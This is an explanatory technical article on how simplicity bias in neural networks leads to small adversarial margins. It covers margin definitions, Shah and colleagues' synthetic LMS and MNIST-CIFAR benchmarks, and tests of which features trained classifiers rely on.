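# Simplicity Bias as a Cause of Small Adversarial Margins in Trained Classifiers

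## Margins, features and the preference for simple solutions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions when more complex ones would fit equally well. Researchers long considered it an advantage, because simple functions tend to stay accurate on new data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) proposed that it also makes networks easy to fool. If a network uses only the simplest feature that predicts the right answer, a small change to that feature may be enough to change its output, even if many other features still indicate the right answer.

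### Boundaries, perturbations and the input margin

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to a class. With two classes, +1 and −1, a neural network typically computes one number, the score, whose sign gives the class. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is zero. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to push it across that boundary without changing its true class.

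Whether a perturbation is small depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. For example, adding 0.1 to each of 100 coordinates makes a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 1.

Two quantities describe how well a classifier withstands such changes. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of points that the classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation of norm at most ε. The input margin, or just "margin" from here on, is the smallest distance from any data point to the decision boundary. A classifier that gets every point right and has margin m has 100% robust accuracy at every budget below m. Beyond m, robust accuracy starts to fall at a rate that depends on how many points lie nearly as close to the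 boundary as the closest one.

For a straight boundary w·x + b = 0, the ℓ2 distance from a point x is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Curved boundaries generally have no such formula, and *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space* notes that the nearest boundary point may not be unique. In practice, researchers search for a small perturbation that changes the predicted class. The size of any such perturbation is an upper bound on the distance, but failing to find one proves little.

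### The other margin

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists three meanings of "margin" in use: a gap between output scores, a distance in input space, and a distance in a network's hidden layers. The first causes the most confusion here because the best-known theorems about training concern it.

A network's output margin is its smallest correct-class score on the training set, the minimum of y·f(x) over all examples. This margin is not useful for comparing networks because scaling up the weights inflates it. For example, in a two-layer network without bias terms and with ReLU units (which pass positive values and replace negative ones with zero), doubling every weight quadruples every score but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore use the normalised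 output margin, which is the output margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of all weights and the score grows as the L-th power of the weights' scale.

For a linear classifier without an offset, L is 1 and the normalised output margin equals the ℓ2 input margin. With one hidden layer, this equality no longer holds. Suppose the inputs are the numbers +1 and −1, and the score is a·ReLU(wx) − a·ReLU(−wx). Setting w = 1, a = 4 or w = 2, a = 2 gives the same function, 4x, with the same boundary at zero and the same input margin of 1. But the squared weight norm is 34 for the first network and 16 for the second, so their normalised output margins are 4/34 (about 0.12) and 4/16 (0.25).

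Lyu and Li note that the normalised output margin, divided by a Lipschitz constant (a cap on how fast the score can change as the input moves), still gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. On this basis, they suggest that longer training might make networks more robust, and they find noticeable improvements in their experiments. But raising this lower bound does not necessarily maximise the distance itself.

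Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that maximising the output margin can conflict with robustness to input perturbations. They considered d-dimensional inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal to one another, with the number of examples proportional to d. Some two-layer ReLU network classifies all these examples correctly and continues to do so under any perturbation up to a size of order √d. However, every network that meets the first-order conditions for a maximal normalised output margin can be made to misclassify by a perturbation whose size stays bounded as d grows.

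Readers can easily miss that "margin" changes meaning between the linear result and its extension to deep networks. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, covers both in a single sentence about "maximum-margin solutions", but only the linear result concerns distance in input space.

### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues observe that most tasks can be solved in several ways. For example, white swans can be told apart from bears by colour or by shape. The colour rule is simple but fails on polar bears, while the shape rule is complex but almost never fails. In their synthetic data, a feature is one coordinate, or one block of coordinates, that predicts the label. Its simplicity depends on the minimum number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature alone. If all positive examples lie above all negative ones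 on some coordinate, one threshold separates them and the count is one. If the classes alternate over five intervals, the count is four.

Under this definition, a feature's simplicity doesn't depend on how well it predicts the label. A coordinate that predicts the label with at most 95% accuracy, using one threshold, is simpler than a coordinate that predicts it perfectly but needs five intervals. The definition is also hard to apply beyond synthetic data, since nobody can count the linear pieces needed for a feature like "shape" in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) make this criticism in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* and propose a definition that doesn't require a list of features. By their definition, a network has simplicity bias if its output depends almost entirely on a projection of the input onto a few directions, even though a second network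 trained only on the remaining directions would also reach high accuracy.

Simplicity has also been defined in other ways. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work that equates it with low-rank solutions and other work that equates it with a short description, in the sense of algorithmic information theory. For image models, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures the bias by how much more strongly the output reacts to coarse, slowly varying parts of a picture than to fine detail.

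A straight boundary on one coordinate is simple under both the linear-pieces count and Morwani's projection, so the choice between them often matters little. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) uses an older measure, in which a network's complexity is the share of data points that have a decision boundary inside a small ℓ∞ box around them. By this measure, a bent boundary with room on both sides is simpler than a straight one that runs close to both classes. The paper's results therefore cannot count as evidence that simple solutions have small margins, because its definition of simplicity almost rules that out.

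### The puzzle as it stood in 2020

Three lines of research conflicted. In the first, researchers attributed generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data from the same source, to simplicity bias. Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to some of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), then trained networks on each set. The networks reached their best accuracy on held-out images before they had fitted the random labels. The share of points near a boundary rose steeply as the networks memorised those labels.

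Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, made the order of learning more precise by measuring how much of a network's early success a linear classifier could account for. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the error on a small batch of examples.) They used mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. When the task was to tell the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, a linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the end of the first phase of training. An artificial classifier with equal accuracy but randomly placed errors accounted for 31%. The linear part then persisted while the network learned more complex functions on top of it, and Nakkiran and colleagues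 suggested that this partly explains why such networks generalise. They also conceded that the right measure of complexity was unclear.

The second line was a theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some straight boundary separates perfectly. Under the logistic loss, the usual training objective, no finite weights are optimal, so the weights grow for ever. But their direction settles down:

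w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here t counts training steps, ŵ is the weight vector of the maximum-margin separator, and the remainder ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that it becomes negligible. Gradient descent approaches the widest margin available to a linear classifier, even though the training objective doesn't explicitly call for a wide margin. It does so very slowly, since the gap in direction typically shrinks like 1/log t, whereas the loss falls like 1/t.

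Neither the maximum-margin theorem nor the studies of simplicity bias explained why real networks are fragile. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that very small perturbations could change the predictions of trained deep networks, and years of proposed defences had not removed the problem. Shah and colleagues argued that a maximum-margin classifier is robust by construction, so the theorem predicts the opposite of what people observed. None of the settings used in the studies of simplicity bias reproduced both the good generalisation and the fragility of real networks.

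Part of the conflict disappears because the theorem's "maximum margin" is the maximum among straight boundaries only. A bent boundary may lie much farther from the same data.

### A straight boundary and a bent one

Shah and colleagues illustrate their answer with two features. In a numerical version of their example, each input has two coordinates that run from −1 to 1. On the first, negative examples fill the range from −1 to −0.1 and positive examples fill the range from 0.1 to 1. On the second, the classes alternate over five intervals separated by gaps of width 0.2. Either coordinate alone determines the label, and the half-gap γ (half the distance between neighbouring intervals of opposite class) is 0.1 on both.

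The vertical line through zero classifies everything correctly using only the first coordinate, with a margin of 0.1. An attacker can change the answer by moving a positive example from 0.1 to just past zero, although the second coordinate still marks the example as positive.

Any two examples of opposite class differ by at least 0.2 on both the first and second coordinates, so by Pythagoras they are at least 0.28 apart. A boundary midway between the classes is therefore at least 0.14, or √2·γ, from every example. No boundary can do better, because each must pass between the closest opposite pair. To keep that distance, the boundary has to bend. Where the second coordinate falls in a positive interval, the boundary bends into the negative half, which is empty at that height, and where the second coordinate falls in a negative interval, the boundary bends the other way.

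With two features, the bend increases the margin by only 41% over the straight line. The gain can grow with the number of features. Shah and colleagues point out that a classifier using all d features can have a margin of order √d, while the margin of one that uses a single feature stays constant. The gain also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, the closest pair of points from opposite classes in this picture is exactly 0.2 apart, so the best possible margin is 0.1, which the straight line already achieves.

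A large network can represent either boundary. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, trained networks learned the straight one and did not respond to the complex features at all, which is known as extreme simplicity bias. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) has a similar drawing, in which a linear classifier has a much smaller margin than a bent one. This is the normalised output margin, so the drawing is relevant to which solution training reaches but does not establish how far the boundary is from the data.

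The proposal amounts to a causal chain with four links:

1. Gradient-based training favours simple features.
2. The trained network relies on the simplest feature alone.
3. Its boundary lies only as far from the data as the gap in that one feature allows, well short of the best possible margin.
4. Small perturbations of that feature change the network's answers.

Each step can fail even when the one before it holds. A network that learns a simple feature first may later use other features too. On the CIFAR-10 task of Nakkiran and colleagues, no linear classifier was very accurate, so enough error remained to drive further learning. A network is most likely to rely only on the simple feature when that feature already classifies nearly every example correctly. Even then, relying on one feature does not always reduce the margin much. If the simple coordinate had a half-gap of 0.5 and the complex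 one 0.05, using both would raise the best margin from 0.5 to about 0.502. And because the margin is a minimum over examples, one example near the boundary can make it tiny while barely changing robust accuracy.

Fragility alone is weak evidence for simplicity bias. Vardi and colleagues' proof that certain networks are fragile does not assume that any feature is simpler than another. A test for simplicity bias therefore has to establish separately which features the network uses.

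## Building test data whose widest possible margin is known

A measured margin is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. Nobody knows the largest possible margin for photographs, so Shah and colleagues constructed data for which a short calculation gives it. They built each coordinate from a one-dimensional block that leaves a gap of chosen width between the classes, then combined 50 such coordinates into one input.

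### Three kinds of block

Each block is generated by sampling a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then a value x whose distribution depends on y. The value x lies between −B and B, and γ sets the half-gap as a fraction of B. The defaults are B = 1 and γ = 0.1.

The linear block draws a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, and sets

x = y·(Bγ + (B − Bγ)·u)

With the defaults, the classes lie on either side of a gap from −0.1 to 0.1, as on the first coordinate of the earlier two-feature example.

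The noisy linear block follows the same rule with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it draws x uniformly between −γ and γ regardless of the label. Any guess about those points is right half the time, so the best accuracy from this coordinate is 1 − p/2, or 95% at the default p = 0.1. Shah and colleagues swap p and 1 − p in one of their two descriptions of this block. Implementing the swapped version would cap the accuracy at 55%.

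The k-slab block divides the range into k intervals, or slabs, that belong to the two classes in turn. Each of the k − 1 gaps has width 2Bγ, and the slabs share the remaining length equally, so the width of one slab is

w = 2B(1 − (k − 1)γ)/k

With the defaults and k = 5, each slab is 0.24 wide. The slabs run from −1 to −0.76, −0.56 to −0.32, −0.12 to 0.12, 0.32 to 0.56 and 0.76 to 1. Four thresholds, at ±0.22 and ±0.66, separate the classes. With k = 7 the slabs are 0.114 wide, and with k = 11 they have zero width. Shah and colleagues have a separate reason for using only 5 and 7. Gradient methods learn these two cases quickly but fail on functions that alternate many times.

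The slabs of one class are not all equally likely. In a 5-slab block, suppose the negative class has the middle slab and the two outermost ones. The centres of neighbouring slabs are s = 0.44 apart. Positive examples lie around ±s, so their variance is about s². Negative examples lie around 0 or ±2s, so their variance is about 4qs² if a share q of them falls in the outer slabs. The two variances match when q = 1/4, the share that Shah and colleagues use. For 7 slabs, they put 1/8 of the relevant class in the outermost pair, and a similar calculation shows that the variances can then match too.

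If the variances differed, a network could classify the data without locating any slab. For example, if negative examples fell in their three slabs equally often, the average of x² would be about 0.52 for negative examples and 0.20 for positive ones. A threshold on the sum of the squares over 49 such coordinates would then classify nearly every example. Besides having equal variances, the two classes have the same mean in each slab coordinate because the slabs are symmetric about zero.

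### Combining the blocks

In the dataset names, L stands for a linear block, S for slabs and M for multiple. Each dataset has d = 50 coordinates by default. Given the label, the sampler draws each coordinate independently.

| Dataset | Coordinates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | 1 linear, 49 five-slab | Main test of whether a network uses harder features alongside an easy one |
| LMS-7 | 1 linear, 49 seven-slab | The same test with harder features, repeated under many training settings |
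| Noisy LMS-7 | 1 noisy linear, 49 seven-slab | Test of whether a network prefers the easy feature even when it is less accurate |
| MS-5 | 50 five-slab | Comparison case in which no feature is simpler than the others |
| MS-(5,7) | 1 five-slab, 49 seven-slab | Test of whether the preference also holds between two nonlinear features |

Shah and colleagues generate 50,000 examples for LMS-5 and MS-5, and 40,000 for noisy LMS-7. They also define a Linear-Slab-Noise dataset, a simplified variant of LMS that makes a proof possible.

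MS-(5,7) is the cleanest test of the five. On LMS-5, the linear coordinate differs from the slab coordinates in more than its number of linear pieces. Its class averages are 1.1 apart, while those of a slab coordinate coincide, and its variance is larger (0.37 against 0.20). A network might therefore favour the linear coordinate because it correlates with the label or because it has a larger variance. Neither explanation works on MS-(5,7), where all the class averages are zero and the two kinds of slab have almost identical variances (0.198 and 0.199).

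The last step is to multiply every input by one random rotation matrix, so that each number entering the network is a mixture of all 50 features. Rotation preserves ℓ2 distances, and therefore the ℓ2 margin, but it changes ℓ∞ distances. Before rotation, crossing the gap on the linear coordinate takes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1. Afterwards, an attacker can change all 50 input numbers at once, and a perturbation of about 0.018 is typically enough. Margins on the rotated data should therefore be measured in ℓ2. The experimenter also has to keep the matrix, because changing a single feature later means undoing the rotation first.

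### The image version

MNIST-CIFAR replaces the linear coordinate with a handwritten digit and the slabs with a photograph. Images in class −1 show a zero from MNIST above an automobile from CIFAR-10, and images in class +1 show a one above a truck. MNIST digits are smaller than CIFAR-10 photographs and have no colour, so Shah and colleagues padded them with zero-valued pixels and copied them into three colour channels. Each combined image is 64 pixels high and 32 wide. Shah and colleagues also built two versions with other pairs of classes, such as airplanes and ships, to check that their results did not depend on the choice of classes.

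The training set has 50,000 images and the test set 10,000, but Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists only 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs each for automobiles and trucks. Each photograph must therefore appear five times on average, presumably with different digits. This makes the complex half harder to learn than the size of the dataset suggests. It is still learnable, since GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling automobiles from trucks without the digits.

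### The widest margin on LMS-5

In the unrotated LMS-5 data, with 50 coordinates and γ = 0.1, a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate has a margin of 0.1, as in the two-feature example.

A classifier that uses every coordinate can do much better. For each coordinate i, let g_i(x_i) be the distance from x_i to the nearest threshold on that coordinate, with a plus sign where the class is positive and a minus sign where it is negative. Every threshold lies in the middle of a gap of width 0.2, so each example is at least 0.1 from it, on the correct side:

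y·g_i(x_i) ≥ 0.1

Now add up the 50 signed distances to get a single score:

F(x) = g_1(x_1) + … + g_50(x_50)

Each term contributes at least 0.1 in the correct direction, so y·F(x) ≥ 50 × 0.1 = 5 for every example.

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ. The distance to a threshold cannot change by more than the point moves, so each g_i changes by at most |δ_i|. The whole score therefore changes by at most |δ_1| + … + |δ_50|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most √50 times the ℓ2 norm of δ. To reach the boundary, where F is zero, the attacker has to change the score by at least 5, which requires

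‖δ‖₂ ≥ 5/√50 ≈ 0.71

This is about seven times the margin of the linear coordinate alone. With d coordinates, the same steps give dγ/√d = γ√d.

No boundary has a margin wider than 0.71, for the same reason as with two features. The closest examples of opposite classes differ by exactly 0.2 on every coordinate, so they are 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart, which is twice 0.71.

The match between the two numbers is an instance of a general result. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that if all points of opposite class are at least 2r apart, some classifier gets every point right under any perturbation smaller than r. Their classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible data point. The proof works for any norm, so the best possible margin is always half the smallest distance between the classes.

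The margin also depends on how the classifier combines the features. If it took a majority vote over the 50 coordinates, an attacker could force a tie by pushing 25 of them across their thresholds. At 0.1 each, that requires a Euclidean distance of as little as 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. Summing the signed distances gives a larger margin because a coordinate just past its threshold adds very little to the total.

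A fairly small network can compute F exactly. Each slab coordinate needs a zigzag with three bends, and each bend takes one ReLU unit. Two more units cover the straight part of all the coordinates together, so a single hidden layer of 149 units with offsets is enough. The widest one-layer networks that Shah and colleagues trained had 2,000 units. If such a network has a margin of 0.1, the cause isn't a lack of capacity.

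The same argument gives the best margin for any smaller set of features. With m of the 50 coordinates it is 0.1 × √m:

| Coordinates used | Best ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.30 |
| 25 | 0.50 |
| 49 (slabs only) | 0.70 |
| 50 | 0.71 |

The linear coordinate is the easiest feature to learn, but it contributes only about 1% of the best margin, so a classifier that ignored it and used all the slabs would lose almost none of that margin.

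These figures apply to every input that the sampler could produce, and a finite sample leaves room for wider margins. Two examples are only 1.41 apart if they lie at the facing edges of neighbouring intervals on all 50 coordinates at once, which practically never happens. A typical pair of examples from opposite classes in LMS-5 is about 4.6 apart. The best margin on 50,000 actual examples is therefore well above 0.71, and a network that uses several slab coordinates may have a larger margin on the sample than the maximum in the table. The figure for the linear coordinate hardly changes, because 50,000 values on one coordinate fill its range almost to the edge. The gap between a simple classifier's margin and the best possible margin is thus wider on the sample than in theory.

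### What can go wrong

In the noiseless datasets, every feature predicts the label perfectly, so a network that ignores the slabs cannot be doing so because they are less accurate. MNIST-CIFAR meets this condition only approximately, since the digits predict the label almost perfectly and GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs. Noisy LMS-7 deliberately makes the simple feature less accurate, so that it is right 95% of the time while each complex feature is always right.

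A network may also ignore the slabs because it had too few examples to learn them, not because it prefers simple features. Retraining on the same number of examples with the simple feature removed tests whether the network can learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues did this for noisy LMS-7, networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units reached about 100% test accuracy on the slabs alone.

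In their standard runs, Shah and colleagues stop training once the loss falls below 0.01, or after 500 passes through the data. A network can reach that loss using the linear coordinate alone, in which case training ends before the slabs have had much chance to affect what it learns. Anyone repeating the experiment should continue some runs far beyond that point to check whether the margin grows.

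### What the construction assumes

The sevenfold gain depends on features that an attacker must change one at a time. In LMS-5, a push along one feature leaves the other 49 unchanged, so the slope of F is only √50. If all 50 features responded to the same direction in input space, the slope could reach 50, and the guaranteed margin would fall to 5/50 = 0.1, no better than the linear coordinate alone. Colour, texture and shape in a photograph share the same pixels, so real features probably lie between these extremes.

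The construction also assumes that the sampler draws each coordinate independently given the label, so every combination of slabs can occur. The pair of examples 1.41 apart exists only for this reason. If some combinations never occurred, 0.71 would still be a valid lower bound, but the best margin could be higher.

The complex features must also survive perturbation. If coordinate i has half-gap γ_i, the best margin is

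√(γ_1² + … + γ_d²)

Weighting each signed distance by its half-gap before adding them up gives the widest possible margin. If the 49 slab coordinates had half-gaps of 0.01, using all of them would raise the margin only from 0.1 to 0.12. The gain is also smaller when the simple feature has a very wide gap. With a half-gap of 0.7 on the linear coordinate and 0.1 on the slabs, using every coordinate raises the margin from 0.7 to 0.99, a gain of 41% instead of the 600% gained when all the half-gaps are equal. Shah and colleagues later varied the gaps in a dataset called AdvMS-(5,7), where the simpler features have narrower gaps.

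MNIST-CIFAR probably violates this assumption in the ℓ∞ norm. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, so the simple half appears to have the wider gap. The ℓ∞ distance between two stacked images is the larger of the distances between their halves. If any digit can appear with any photograph, the half with the wider gap therefore determines the best possible margin by itself. A network that ignores the photographs then loses no worst-case ℓ∞ margin, unless automobiles and trucks are much farther apart than the closest CIFAR-10 classes. It may still lose some margin in ℓ2.

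One reviewer of the paper by Shah and colleagues objected more broadly that one can always construct a dataset on which a given learning method fails. He or she saw no evidence that the synthetic datasets were realistic, and thought MNIST-CIFAR was not enough on its own. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had justified the assumption that MNIST is simpler than CIFAR-10. These criticisms limit what the benchmark can show about photographs, but they matter less for testing training methods. If a method cannot widen the margin where all the features are clean and learnable, there is little reason to expect it to do so where they are not.

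*Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) provides some indirect evidence on the ordering of the two halves. It paired the same target images with a second image that was either easier or harder to learn, then blanked out the second image at test time. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the second image was the harder one and fell to about 50% when it was the easier one. Which half a network uses therefore depends on their relative difficulty, which researchers can measure by training on each half separately.

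### Later versions

Most later versions are used to study accuracy when a misleading feature stops predicting the label, and few keep a known margin. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, replaced the slabs with Gaussian clusters to make the data more realistic, but the clusters overlap, so there is no gap to measure. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) used a checkerboard of Gaussian clusters and pretrained some networks on other data to reach a wider margin. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) kept the slabs in a two-dimensional version and allowed more than two classes.

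With images, the usual change is to make the digit predict the label imperfectly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) used a family of datasets called Dominoes, in which the photograph determines the label and the digit matches it in 95%, 99% or 100% of cases. Vasudeva and colleagues used the 95% and 99% settings. *HSFM* (2026) lowered the match to about 90%, with 3,592 agreeing and 398 disagreeing training images in each class. *Freeze then Train* (2022) made both halves unreliable by flipping a chosen share of the labels in each source dataset before joining the images. When the match is below 100%, a network that relies on the digit makes mistakes during training that it can reduce by learning the photograph, unlike in the original MNIST-CIFAR.

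Teney and colleagues extended the idea to four images, as Ecosyste.ms' *Collages dataset* describes. Each collage combines blocks from MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). All four blocks predict the label in training, but in each of the four test sets only one does, so the test results show which blocks a classifier has learned.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses toy inputs with two linear coordinates instead of features that differ in their number of linear pieces. One coordinate has size β_c and always matches the label, while the other has size β_s and matches it with probability α. In the experiments, learning changes qualitatively around the point where β_s(2α − 1) exceeds β_c. A feature counts as easy here because it is large and usually matches the label, so the data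 cannot test whether networks prefer features that need fewer linear pieces.

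## Testing which feature a classifier uses and how near its boundary lies

We would expect a margin of about 0.1 on LMS-5 from a network that uses only the linear coordinate, but such a margin doesn't prove that the network ignores the other coordinates. Shah and colleagues tested both which features their networks used and how easily small perturbations made them misclassify inputs. Below, S is the simplest feature in a dataset and S^c is all the others.

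### The procedure

1. **Randomise S.** For each test example, replace the value of S with the value from another test example chosen at random, leave everything else alone, and run the trained network on the result.
2. **Randomise S^c.** Do the same with all the complex features, keeping S as it was.
3. **Compare the scores.** Plot the network's scores for each class before and after each replacement.
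4. **Retrain without S.** This is the control described earlier, which checks that the network can learn the complex features at all.

The replacement values are as realistic as the originals but unrelated to the label. A network that uses only S is right when the donor example has the same label and wrong otherwise, so its S-randomised accuracy is 50%. Its S^c-randomised accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy.

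The widest-margin classifier on LMS-5, which sums the signed distances on all 50 coordinates, would produce the opposite pattern. Randomising S, the linear coordinate, would leave its accuracy at essentially 100% because that coordinate contributes so little to the sum, while randomising the 49 slabs would cut its accuracy to 50%.

The 49 slab values should all come from the same donor, as they do in Shah and colleagues' definition. If each value came from a different donor, about half the slabs would indicate each class and their effects would largely cancel, so a network that used the slabs could still get most answers right from S.

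Blanking out a feature instead of replacing it is also risky. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* gives the example of a black rectangle in place of an MNIST digit. Ones have fewer white pixels than zeros, so a network may treat the rectangle as a one and still base its answer on that half of the image.

### Why unchanged scores are stronger evidence

Accuracy cannot distinguish a network that uses only S from one in which S merely outweighs everything else. Suppose a network's score is 3a + b, where a is +1 or −1 according to the class that S indicates, and b is the same for S^c. The score always has the same sign as a, so the S-randomised accuracy is 50% and the S^c-randomised accuracy is 100%, as if b were absent.

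Every positive example scores 4 on the original data, but half of them score only 2 after S^c is randomised. If the network ignored S^c, their scores would not change.

The difference also affects the margin. On the two-feature data described earlier, weighting the signed distances 3 to 1 gives a margin of 0.126, compared with 0.1 for the first coordinate alone.

Shah and colleagues also report AUC, here the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of examples the network labels positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the network finds. The curve plots precision against recall as the score threshold varies. With equally common classes, a random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. In the 3a + b example, randomising S lowers the AUC to about 0.8, which is above 0.5 because b still contributes to the score. Randomising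 S^c leaves it at 1 because every positive still scores above every negative.

Comparing each example's score before and after the replacement is a stricter check than comparing histograms, because two histograms can match even when individual scores have changed.

### What the networks relied on

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, each with one or two layers, on their synthetic data. The recurrent networks process the coordinates as a sequence. On MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues trained four standard image classifiers.

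| Dataset | Networks | AUC, S randomised | AUC, S^c randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50, DenseNet121 | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

The score distributions agree with the AUCs. For a fully connected network with 100 hidden units, randomising every complex feature barely changed the scores of the positive examples, while randomising S shuffled the scores across the two classes. Plots of the decision boundary against S and the most influential complex coordinate also showed that the boundary depended only on S.

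The networks showed the same preference on MS-(5,7), where S is a slab feature rather than a linear one. The linear coordinate's larger variance and correlation with the label therefore cannot fully explain the LMS-5 result.

Adding complex features did not help. With 249 of them and one simple feature, a network with 2,000 hidden units still relied only on the simple one. If every half-gap is 0.1, the best margin on such data is 0.1 × √250, or about 1.58, nearly 16 times what the simple feature alone allows. (In describing this experiment, one sentence of the paper attributes both outcomes to S^c. The paper's definitions and other results make clear which is which.)

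With S removed, the networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy on the slabs. Even GoogLeNet, which reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, did not use them once the digits were present.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, found the same pattern on MNIST-CIFAR with a four-layer fully connected network, but always drew the donor from the opposite class rather than at random. Swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs left the error unchanged. Results from this version are easier to interpret because accuracy falls to 0%, instead of 50%, when a feature fully controls the answer.

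A network that uses only the digit is just as confident when the photograph contradicts the digit as when the two agree. Shah and colleagues therefore warn that methods that use a network's scores to detect unusual inputs may miss such conflicts.

### When the simple feature is less accurate

A network that ignores the slabs loses no accuracy on LMS-5, but can reach at most 95% on noisy LMS-7. Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers of 100, 200 or 300 units on 40,000 examples. For each network, they searched over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, and kept the settings that worked best on held-out data.

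Test accuracy ranged from 94.0% to 94.9%. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced it to about 50%, so the networks had not learned to use the slabs, even though using them would have removed nearly all their errors. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce ordinary accuracy as well as robustness.

This experiment also addresses an objection to the LMS-5 result, where training could stop before the slabs had much effect. On noisy LMS-7, the linear coordinate is unrelated to the label in a tenth of the examples. Even the best possible use of that coordinate leaves an average logistic loss of about 0.1 × ln 2, or 0.07, well above the stopping point of 0.01. The networks therefore had to learn more than the simple feature to reach the stopping point. Their training accuracy rose to between 98.4% and 99.9%, but test accuracy stayed at the limit of the linear coordinate, which suggests that they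 memorised individual noisy examples instead of learning the slabs.

The outcome may depend on the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest combined description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but only once, while the bits needed for unpredicted labels grow with the number of examples. On noisy LMS-7, the slabs would save about 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the training set, so by this reasoning a larger training set could eventually make them worth learning. On LMS-5 they would save nothing, because the linear coordinate already predicts every label, so more data should make no difference. Networks in the paper followed the predicted sequence of features on a partly synthetic benchmark, but this does not establish how many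 examples noisy LMS-7 would need.

The results differ on image data. The networks in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* learned the photographs well when the digit matched the label in only 95% or 99% of training images. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* also reports that the photograph starts to matter once the digit no longer predicts the label well enough. One possible reason is that a mismatched digit clearly indicates the wrong label, so relying on it produces a large loss. In noisy LMS-7, the misleading values all lie in a narrow band around zero, where the network can give an uncertain answer. Seven-slab features may also be harder to learn than photographs of cars and trucks.

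### Measuring the distance to the boundary

A gradient attack starts from a correctly classified example and repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most reduces the correct-class score, until the classifier's answer changes. The size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the attack may have missed a closer boundary point. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, stress that a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. They combine several attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each example, which tightens the bound but doesn't make it exact.

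A much better check is possible when the features are known. If a network uses only the linear coordinate of LMS-5, its boundary is a flat surface at some value t of that coordinate. To find t, the experimenter holds the other 49 coordinates fixed and moves the linear one until the predicted class changes. If every example gives the same t, the distance from an example to the boundary is |x₁ − t|. The margin is 0.1 if t is 0, and 0.07 if t is 0.03.

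The same reasoning predicts the whole robust-accuracy curve. The size of the linear coordinate is uniform between 0.1 and 1, so with t = 0 the robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget ε between those values is

(1 − ε)/0.9

At a budget of 0.5, this gives a robust accuracy of 56%, while the widest-margin classifier would still have 100%. If robust accuracy under an attack stays above this line, either the attack is too weak or the network uses more than the linear coordinate.

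An experimenter who reports only average distances to the boundary will understate the benefit of using every feature. The median distance is 0.55 for the network that uses only the linear coordinate, while a typical example lies about 1.24 from the boundary of the classifier that adds up all 50 signed distances. These distances differ by a little over twofold, but the margins differ sevenfold.

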